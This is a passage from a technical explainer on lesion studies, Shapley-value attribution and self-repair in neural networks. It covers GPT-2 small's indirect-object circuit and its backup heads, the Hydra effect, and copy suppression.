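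Agreement with a second measurement is not enough reason to trust a ranking, because both may miss the same effects. Single lesions that greatly changed the correlations between neurons' activity also tended to lower the score, so the activity data seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking. But both measurements came from removing one part at a time, so both missed any effect that appears only when two parts are removed. The Shapley values had no such relation to the activity data.

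Recording activity without lesions can mislead too. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) calculated Shapley values at each moment for a network that predicts a chaotic signal. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, but the neuron contributed a lot to the output because of how the rest of the network transformed its activity.

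### Lesions in brains and in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. A stricter version is double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs behaviour X but not Y, and damage to another impairs Y but not X. Researchers usually conclude that the two regions contribute independently. But each lesion is a single ablation, so a double dissociation can't show what happens when both regions are damaged.

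James Sprague found an example in cats in 1966. A large lesion at the back of the cortex on one side left the cats unable to respond to objects on the opposite side, but removing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, from the undamaged side partly restored their vision (*Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*). Sprague proposed that the removal released the other colliculus from inhibition. Neuroscientists now call recovery after a second lesion a Sprague effect. *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* reports this effect in rodents, where inactivating a frontal region on both sides reversed the bias caused by inactivating it on one side.

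Sprague's explanation was wrong about which part mattered. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a later experiment with ibotenic acid, which inactivates neurons but spares the nerve fibres passing between them. Injecting it into the colliculus did not produce the recovery. The surgery had worked by cutting inhibitory fibres that passed through the colliculus on their way to the other side. Silencing neuron 0 has a similar problem, because it removes 11 connections with different effects.

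Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip used in early Atari consoles, disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing certain others stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, for example.

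Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition that are not specific to any game. Fakhar and Hilgetag cite the experiment as a reason to lesion several parts at once, but joint lesions would not fix this problem. A Shapley value for each transistor would still measure its contribution to starting Donkey Kong, when what the transistor actually does is help add two numbers. Jonas and Kording suggest isolating a simpler behaviour instead, for instance by making the chip repeat one mathematical operation.

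Fakhar and Hilgetag used multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues developed in 2004. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005), Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues applied the method to living organisms, where researchers can rarely test every combination. For eight pairs of sensory neurons in a worm, they had results for 31 of the 256 possible combinations and used a statistical model to predict the rest. One pair had a negative value for moving towards attractive chemicals, which fits other evidence that this pair helps the worm avoid toxic ones.

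### What the Shapley axioms assume

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions listed by Dixit and colleagues. Each condition involves an assumption when the players are parts of a network.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole effect. This assumes that there is a fixed total to divide and that all of it belongs to the components under study, even though the rest of the network also helps to produce it.
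- Symmetry: two components get equal shares if adding either one to any set of the others changes the score by the same amount. This assumes that only the score matters, so a perfect backup that never operates in the intact model gets as much credit as the component it backs up.
- Null player: a component gets zero if it makes no difference to any set. This assumes that the researcher's score and prompts would show whatever the component does.
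- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares for those two. This suits averages over prompts, but not a pass mark, because passing a combined test is different from adding up passes on its parts.

A component with a Shapley value of zero can still matter, because the null-player condition does not work in reverse. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) describe two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when only one is present. They use the example to show that the formula takes every case into account. But if the score is 1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, each neuron's Shapley value is ½ (0 − 1) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0, even though removing either neuron from the intact network would lower the score from 1 to 0.

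### Neuron Shapley and 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou were the first to calculate Shapley values for the parts of a large network. They studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern wherever it occurs in an image. To ablate a filter, they replaced its output with its mean over a set of images. An exact calculation would require testing 2^17,216 subsets of filters, so they started from the intact network, removed filters in random orders and averaged the drop in accuracy caused by removing each one.

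Two shortcuts made it practical to estimate the Shapley values. First, once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm counts the effect of all later removals in that order as zero. Second, it keeps a confidence range for each filter's value and samples a filter again only if its range still includes the cutoff for the top 100. In a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples for most filters from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the slower method's.

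Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their importance for recognising four particular classes, such as zebras. Removing the top filters by Shapley value hurt recognition more than removing the top filters by single ablation. These are joint ablations, so they are good evidence that the Shapley ranking finds groups of filters the network needs, but they give little evidence about what any one filter in the group does.

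The same method can find parts that do harm. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classifies gender from photographs of faces and removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values, which measured each filter's contribution to accuracy on a demographically balanced set. Accuracy for black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. An attack that alters images imperceptibly succeeded nearly 100% of the time against Inception-v3. Removing 16 filters lowered that rate to 0.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knew which filters were missing could design a new attack.

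They also trained a network with dropout, which randomly disables filters during training and so should encourage redundancy. As expected, removing important filters harmed this network less, and its Shapley values were closer to zero. But removing the top 30 filters still destroyed its performance.

### Damaged networks and the choice of weights

One objection to the Shapley value is that most of the networks in the average never occur in practice. The average gives equal weight to each possible number of surviving components, so about half the weight goes to networks that have lost at least half of their other components. Ghorbani and Zou's first shortcut made the calculation almost ten times faster, which suggests that Inception-v3 no longer worked for around nine-tenths of a typical random order. It is hard to see why a filter's function in a working classifier should depend on what it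 adds to networks that can't classify images.

However, some damaged networks are informative. The connection from −4 in the Space Invaders network shows its harmful effect only when the self-connection is missing, and this explains what the self-connection is for. The Shapley formula can't take into account which kinds of damage are worth including.

The weights are also a convention. Suppose a behaviour needs three components, so each makes a difference only when the other two are present. The Shapley formula gives that case a weight of 1/3, so each component gets 1/3. An average that weighted all four possible combinations of the other two equally would be just as easy to justify, but it would give each component 1/4. The shares would then add up to only 3/4, which the efficiency condition rules out. That condition is sensible for dividing a bill, but a researcher who wants to know what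 a component is for may not need the shares to add up to 1.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) lets the researcher choose the weights. The method draws a set of attention heads, replaces their outputs with those from a contrasting prompt, and holds a random selection of later heads at their normal outputs so that they can't compensate. It then averages the effect over many draws. In GPT-2 small, when the researchers patched each group without holding anything fixed, the backup heads for the Mary-and-John task had a larger effect than the main heads (0.74 against 0.14). With other heads held fixed, the main heads had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60).

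For larger models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues train the sampling distribution to increasingly favour sets of heads with large effects, so that irrelevant combinations don't make up most of the average. The resulting ranking depends on what the researchers train the distribution to favour, but they at least have to state that choice.

### What the average leaves out about how parts combine

A Shapley value includes a component's share of every interaction but doesn't show what the interaction is, so it can't be used to tell an AND gate from an OR gate. Fakhar and Hilgetag accept this and treat the values as a guide to which parts to examine more closely. They used them that way here, and learned what the self-connection does from the wiring.

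Kaufman and colleagues' answer was to publish the combinations themselves. They studied yeast with various genes missing and measured how well it survived ultraviolet light, which damages DNA. They then wrote survival as a sum of terms for different groups of genes and kept only the largest:

survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

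Each gene is 1 if present and 0 if missing. The formula clearly shows that nothing works without RAD18. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the genes in it, so RAD18 gets half of each two-gene term and a third of each three-gene term, for a total of 0.425. REV3 gets 0.247. These values correctly rank RAD18 first but don't show that it is indispensable.

REV3 makes an enzyme that can copy damaged DNA, yet the formula still gives a survival of 0.17 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.39 without REV3. From this, Kaufman and colleagues inferred that yeast probably has another enzyme that does the same job, and suggested the one made by the RAD30 gene.

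Shapley interaction indices are a more general solution. They assign a number to each component and each pair of components, averaging the pair's interaction over different sets of the others. There are several versions because the axioms no longer determine a single answer without further conditions. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) compares some of them on a function with one individual effect and one interaction. The Shapley–Taylor index separates the two, whereas applying the Shapley formula to its own output counts a quarter of the interaction as an individual effect of each variable.

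Interactions between pairs are not always enough to describe a behaviour. In the example of a behaviour that needs three components, two of them have no interaction when the third is missing and an interaction of 1 when it is present. An index that also has a term for the whole trio can give the pair 0. An index that averages over the third component gives the pair ½, which makes it look as if the two could achieve something by themselves. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that the standard indices differ in this way on a similar three-part problem.

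They recommend reporting a range instead of an average. For each component, they record its smallest gain in any context, its gain by itself and its largest gain in any context. They call the gap between the first two redundancy and the gap between the last two synergy. They tested all 1,024 subsets of 10 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. One head had an individual score of −0.02, so a researcher patching heads one at a time would probably have ignored it, but its synergy was 0.46. However, that figure comes from the most favourable of 512 contexts. Because the largest gain can never be below the individual one, some synergy is almost guaranteed, and the context that produces it may be a badly damaged network.

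Computing time limits all of these approaches. Inception-v3's filters form about 148 million pairs, and a full list of interactions would be too long to read even if someone could calculate it. Dixit and colleagues needed just under nine days on one high-end processor to run 1,000 random orders for Mixtral's 256 experts, and they did not calculate any interactions in that run.

### Uses on transformers in 2025 and 2026

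Dixit and colleagues found that Mixtral relies heavily on a few experts and can lose many others with little effect on accuracy. One expert in an early layer contributed far more than any other to arithmetic, language identification and recalling capital cities. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. On a set of school maths problems, removing the 40 experts with the highest values for arithmetic reduced accuracy from about 65% to zero, while removing the 70 with the lowest values reduced it by only 14%.

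*Circuit Fingerprints* applies the formula to smaller parts, dividing a head's credit among its three inputs: its query (what the current position is looking for), its keys (what earlier positions offer as a match) and its values (the information it moves). In GPT-2 small, the query got most of the credit in heads that output the right name, while the keys got most of it in heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. This partly shows how a head works, but the score being divided measures how well the head's output lines up with the answer, not the model's final behaviour.

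Two pruning studies show that the meaning of a head's Shapley value depends on the score used to compute it. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Shapley-based values to decide which attention heads to set to zero in code-completion tasks. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* also uses them to choose which heads to remove, but its score is the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, which measures how varied they are. A head with a high value in the second study has varied attention or shares little with other heads, but it need not contribute to any behaviour.

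In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether Shapley values for a model's features predict the effects of changing them. The features were directions in GPT-2 small's activations that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had learned to pick out. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier to judge the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and calculated each feature's Shapley value for the classifier's output. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 small and measured how far its output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

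Shapley values and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But the Shapley values correlated at only about 0.27 with the size of the measured effects, and not significantly with their direction. The Shapley values described what the classifier relied on, whereas the interventions tested GPT-2 small. Fakhar and Hilgetag's analysis avoids this mismatch because every score they averaged came from running the lesioned network itself.

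## How GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name

Researchers have applied most of these measures to the same attention heads, which let GPT-2 small finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so they call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random and putting the two names in either order. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

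They also made a contrasting set of sentences, called ABC, each with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name appears twice, so there is no single right answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its mean output over ABC sentences built from the same template. A mean over the ordinary test sentences would still carry the information that a name repeats, because every one of those sentences repeats a name.

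### Working back from the answer

A head can affect the answer directly, by writing to the logits, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues separated these routes with path patching. To measure a head's direct effect, they swapped in its output from an ABC sentence and held every other head at its normal output, so that no other head could pass the change on. They used path patching to find the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on back to the start of the sentence, which gave them seven groups of heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

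| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Do the same job, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
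| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Supply the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also tested these roles without ablation. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers pass the same test with the sign reversed. They speculate that these two negative heads stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

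Their most informative experiment on the S-inhibition heads used carefully chosen contrasts. These heads could be telling the name movers which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues built sentences that changed the name, the position or both, and pasted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into normal runs. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

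where position is 1 if that signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and name is 1 if correct, 0 if random and −1 if reversed. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary. Removing the heads would have shown how much the model depends on them, but not that they carry two signals whose effects roughly add.

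The position signal appears to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with the position changed did at least 88% as much damage as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names but the same position did less than 8% as much.

The account also led to a prediction about the model's mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

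### The heads that appeared after a knockout

Most groups contain several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together to see whether they had missed any others. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with the three heads ablated and found that other heads were now producing the answer.

They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of these (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) behave like name movers in the intact model. L10H2 and L11H9 copy both names equally, L11H2 copies John more, and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

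Both negative name movers also opposed the right answer less after the knockout, and L10H7 began to support it. Wang and colleagues guess that dropout during training made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues then ran three tests on the 26 heads. To test faithfulness, they ablated everything outside the circuit and compared the result with the full model. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46.

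That test is too easy to pass. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative name movers, fell short of the full model by only 0.1. A researcher who relied on faithfulness would have preferred it and left out half of the heads. The difference doesn't appear until researchers ablate the name movers in both the full model and the small circuit, because only the full model still performs well without them.

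The completeness test generalises that comparison. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this number should be small:

|score of the circuit without K − score of the full model without K|

There are too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets, whole groups, and sets they built greedily to make the gap as large as possible. The gap was small for the random sets and whole groups, but it reached 3.09 for the greedy sets, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of the greedy sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. These large gaps show that the circuit is incomplete, but it is hard to say what is missing because the worst sets mix heads from several groups.

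Minimality requires each head to make a difference after some other set of heads is removed. This is easy to meet because the researcher can choose the set. The backups pass only because that set can include the name movers. Even with the name movers gone, removing L9H0 or L11H9 lowered the circuit's score only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

### One head, two very different scores

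In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's noising and denoising effects on 1,000 pairs of normal and ABC sentences. A head's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model.

The interaction is large for L9H9. Pasting its normal output into a run on an ABC sentence raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest increase for any head. But pasting its ABC output into a normal run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction is −2.281. The rest of the model makes up for almost nine-tenths of the effect L9H9 has by itself.

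The table gives the figures for six heads, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. The last column is the average of the two effects, which equals the head's Shapley value if the head and the rest of the model are the only two players.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) | 1.43 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) | 0.31 |
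| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) | 0.30 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) | 0.55 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) | 0.60 |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) | −1.43 |

L9H6 is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on single ablation. It copies the right name and is the second most helpful head in the model by denoising, but it ranks third from the bottom by noising because ablating it improves the logit difference. The four backups that resemble name movers also drop, from between 4th and 12th by denoising to between 15th and 128th by noising, though three of them stay in the top 26.

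Denoising instead misses most of the early part of the circuit. The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. This is because neither Mary nor John appears in the ABC sentences, so steering the name movers away from John cannot direct them to Mary. For the same reason, L8H6 drops from 1st by noising to 133rd by denoising.

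The result changes again if the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names. The two rankings then almost agree, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. Agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't guarantee that either identifies the whole mechanism.

These figures are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads the denoising effect varies between sentence pairs by more than its mean. The interaction also doesn't identify which other components are responsible, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in pairs. L5H5's noising effect falls from 1.08 to about 0.58 when L8H6 is also ablated, as expected if L8H6 passes on information from L5H5. Ablating L8H6 also halves the harm done by L10H7, from 1.25 to 0.62. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions with the rest of the model, but L8H6 makes L5H5 more helpful and L10H7 more harmful.

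### Why removing every head does less damage

Whole sets of heads can interact too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the model's heads into two sets, the 26 in the circuit and the other 118. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads also had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs, so the result doesn't come from a few odd sentences.

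The 118 outside heads are useful as long as the circuit works, since ablating them alone costs 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. The calculation for the whole model is

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

where 2.52 is the interaction between the two sets. It is positive, so the two sets need each other.

The result is less strange given the starting score. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56, so a drop of 3.68 leaves the score close to zero, where it should be if no head carries any information about Mary or John. A drop of 4.75 takes the score well below zero, which means the model clearly prefers John. An ablation effect larger than the original score is a sign that the damaged model is doing something new, not just doing the task less well.

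Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one. The researchers who first described that circuit had not ablated its parts in combination. Ablating one early MLP worsened performance by 0.374 and ablating the next worsened it by 0.517, but ablating both worsened it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum.

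### Searching for heads that matter only after a loss

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to ablate a whole group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* generalizes this into a search method. It takes the three name movers as the primary set and ranks the other 141 heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows when the name movers are also ablated.

The experiments set ablated outputs to zero and used sentences on which the logit difference started at 2.57. They show clearly why single ablations can't be added up:

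| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing one group lowers performance by 0.28 and removing the other lowers it by 0.30, but removing both lowers it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. The interaction is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72, and the negative sign means that the groups can replace each other.

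Slightly more than half of the recovery after the name movers were ablated came from heads that nobody had labelled as backups. Before the ablation, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference. After it, the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the remaining 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39.

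Another experiment points to the negative name movers. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) mean-ablated many combinations of name movers, backups and negative name movers, and tried to predict the effects of new combinations. Summing a separate effect for each head gave an average error of 0.486. Including interactions between the three groups reduced this to 0.395, but a single interaction term, between name movers and negative name movers, did just as well. Erramilli cautions that this doesn't prove one pair of groups is responsible. It shows that a good prediction didn't need a separate interaction between name movers and backups.

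The search worked well on the eight labelled backups, with an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Single ablation scored 0.603, and the best of the standard methods that look only at the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 0.40, so the search depends on choosing the right primary set. Its list still needs checking, because only four of the eight backups were in the top eight.

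### A dormant backup and a useless head

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that some backups are invisible to any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model. The idea is to build a model with two heads, b and n, that look the same until something breaks. Let q be 1 when the primary set works and 0 when it is missing, and let b and n both have an activation of 1. The part of the output that matters is

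q + (1 − q) × b

Head n is useless because it does not appear in the formula. When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b does, so ablating b changes nothing and the slope of the output with respect to b is zero, just as for n. The two heads also have the same activation, so any score calculated from these three facts must be the same for both. When q is 0, the output equals b, so ablating b destroys the output, while ablating n still changes nothing.

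The proof is correct, but it covers only perfectly dormant backups and those three kinds of information. GPT-2 small's backups can be found in other ways. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.96, without any ablation. Ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gives 0.93. Both methods require some knowledge of the mechanism, either what a name mover looks like or which heads are name movers. The conditional search also requires knowing the primary set, but the researcher doesn't have to guess what a replacement would look like.

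Evidence from beyond this circuit is weaker. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also compared the ranking with a direct measure of how much each head repairs, across twelve combinations of sentence template and primary set. The average rank correlation was only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of the 12. In eight other models, removing the heads the paper selected did more damage than removing random ones, but in three of the eight, removing the next most obvious heads of the same type did even more.

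### Do the backups really take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this account. If the backups take over from the name movers, ablating a backup should do more harm once the name movers are gone. But for three of the four backups that resemble name movers (L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10), the effect of ablation changed by no more than 0.02. It changed most for heads that look less like name movers. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

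Part of the conflict is only apparent, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* mostly reports on the eight backups together, and an average can rise even if several heads do nothing new. In its experiments, the average loss from ablating one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102 when the name movers were missing. The average rise in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures is even larger, at 0.13, but more than half of it comes from L11H2.

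The choice of replacement value may explain some of the remaining difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets a name mover's output to zero, so later heads receive nothing from it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace it with the head's output on an ABC sentence, where the head presumably still copies a name, though the wrong one. Later heads could easily respond to a missing output but not to a wrong name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its search with other replacement values and got similar results, including an AUC of 0.961 with randomly drawn outputs. However, it drew those outputs from any position in ordinary test sentences, which is not the same test as using the output from a matching ABC sentence.

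The two papers also use different measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues look only at the difference between the two names' logits, whereas the conditional search measures changes across the whole vocabulary. A head that raises both names' logits equally would have a large effect on the second measure and none on the first. The choice of measure matters a lot here because less than 1% of each backup's effect, by squared size, lay in the direction that separates the two names. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a gradient-based version of the search that used only the logit difference also did well, with an AUC of 0.938.

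Whether a head counts as a backup depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues chose the eight for their direct effect on the logits after the knockout, holding the other heads fixed. A head could pass that test without changing what it does. It could also write more strongly in favour of "Mary" while later heads cancelled the increase, so that its direct effect grew but its ablation effect did not. If a backup is a head that matters more after other heads are knocked out, L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 do not qualify under Vaidyanathan and colleagues' test, even though all three can copy the right name.

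Holding heads fixed helps to separate these possibilities. With the name movers gone, ablating all eight backups causes a further drop of 1.02. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also held the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the name movers' removal, and this caused a drop of 0.57. So a little over half of what the backups contribute in the damaged model is a response to the damage, and the rest is roughly what they were already writing. These figures are for all eight heads together, and neither paper gives them head by head for both replacement values, so it is unclear which heads are recruited, which were already helping, and whether some are better described as standing counterweights to other heads.

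## Self-repair after ablation: recruited backups or standing opposition

When researchers ablate the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads contribute more to the correct name. Some of these heads may start doing something new because the name movers are gone. Others may have been counteracting the name movers all along and now have less to counteract. The model partly recovers in both cases, which researchers call self-repair, but other heads take over the name movers' function only in the first.

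### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its ablation effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its outputs from other prompts.

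"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most prompts and layers, the effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This was unexpected, because ablating a layer should also harm later layers that use its output. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The compensation followed the size of the loss most closely at layer 23, where almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

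DeepMind trained this model without any form of dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. Dropout could still have added to the effect in GPT-2 small, as Wang and colleagues guessed.

*The Hydra Effect* includes a toy model of each response. The version below makes the repair partial, as it usually is in practice. Component C adds 1 to the score in both columns. As a backup, B adds 0.7 only if C is missing, whereas as a counterweight it subtracts 0.7 only if C is present.

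| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither), v(B), v(C), v(BC) | 0, 0.7, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0.3 |
| Single ablation of C: v(BC) − v(B) | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |
| Restoring C alone: v(C) − v(neither) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Interaction: v(BC) − v(B) − v(C) + v(neither) | 1 − 0.7 − 1 + 0 = −0.7 | 0.3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −0.7 |
| Single ablation of B: v(BC) − v(C) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 |
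| Shapley value of B: ½ (restoring + single) | ½ (0.7 + 0) = 0.35 | ½ (0 − 0.7) = −0.35 |

Every measurement of C is the same in both systems. Ablating C also raises B's contribution by 0.7 in both, from 0 to 0.7 if B is a backup and from −0.7 to 0 if it is a counterweight. A researcher who ablates C and lists the components whose contributions rose therefore can't tell the two kinds of B apart. The interaction between B and C is negative in both systems, which usually suggests that two components can replace each other, but the counterweight could never do C's work. Ablating B in the intact model does distinguish them, because the score stays the same without the backup and improves without the counterweight.

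### A head that suppresses copying

L10H7, one of the negative name movers that oppose the name movers, has a role on ordinary text that is unrelated to repair. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied this head on web text like GPT-2's training data. When the text is "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, leaving more probability for "war". The name movers' prediction of "Mary" triggers the same response, which is why the head seems to work against the right answer on that task.

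To check how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except lowering the logits of earlier words that the model was already predicting. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. L10H7 scored highest, but similar restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which makes the figure less decisive. The weights provide separate evidence. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most.

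When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, L10H7 and the other negative name mover accounted for 39% of the self-repair in later heads. These two heads suppressed "Mary" less because there was no confident prediction of it to suppress. The backup name movers responded through a different mechanism. In the intact model, when a name mover copies a name, it causes the negative heads to attend to that name more and the backups to attend to it less. Ablating the name movers removes both effects, so the backups attend to the name more and copy it.

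### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, mostly on samples of ordinary text, and calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many later heads showed some self-repair in every model family. The repair was rarely complete on average, and it varied so much from token to token that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

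Part of the recovery came from normalization rather than from backup or opposing components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining contributions to the logits. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, though no other component has changed its output.

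Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. The rescaling also depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small Pythia model, the residual stream shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and all under zero ablation.

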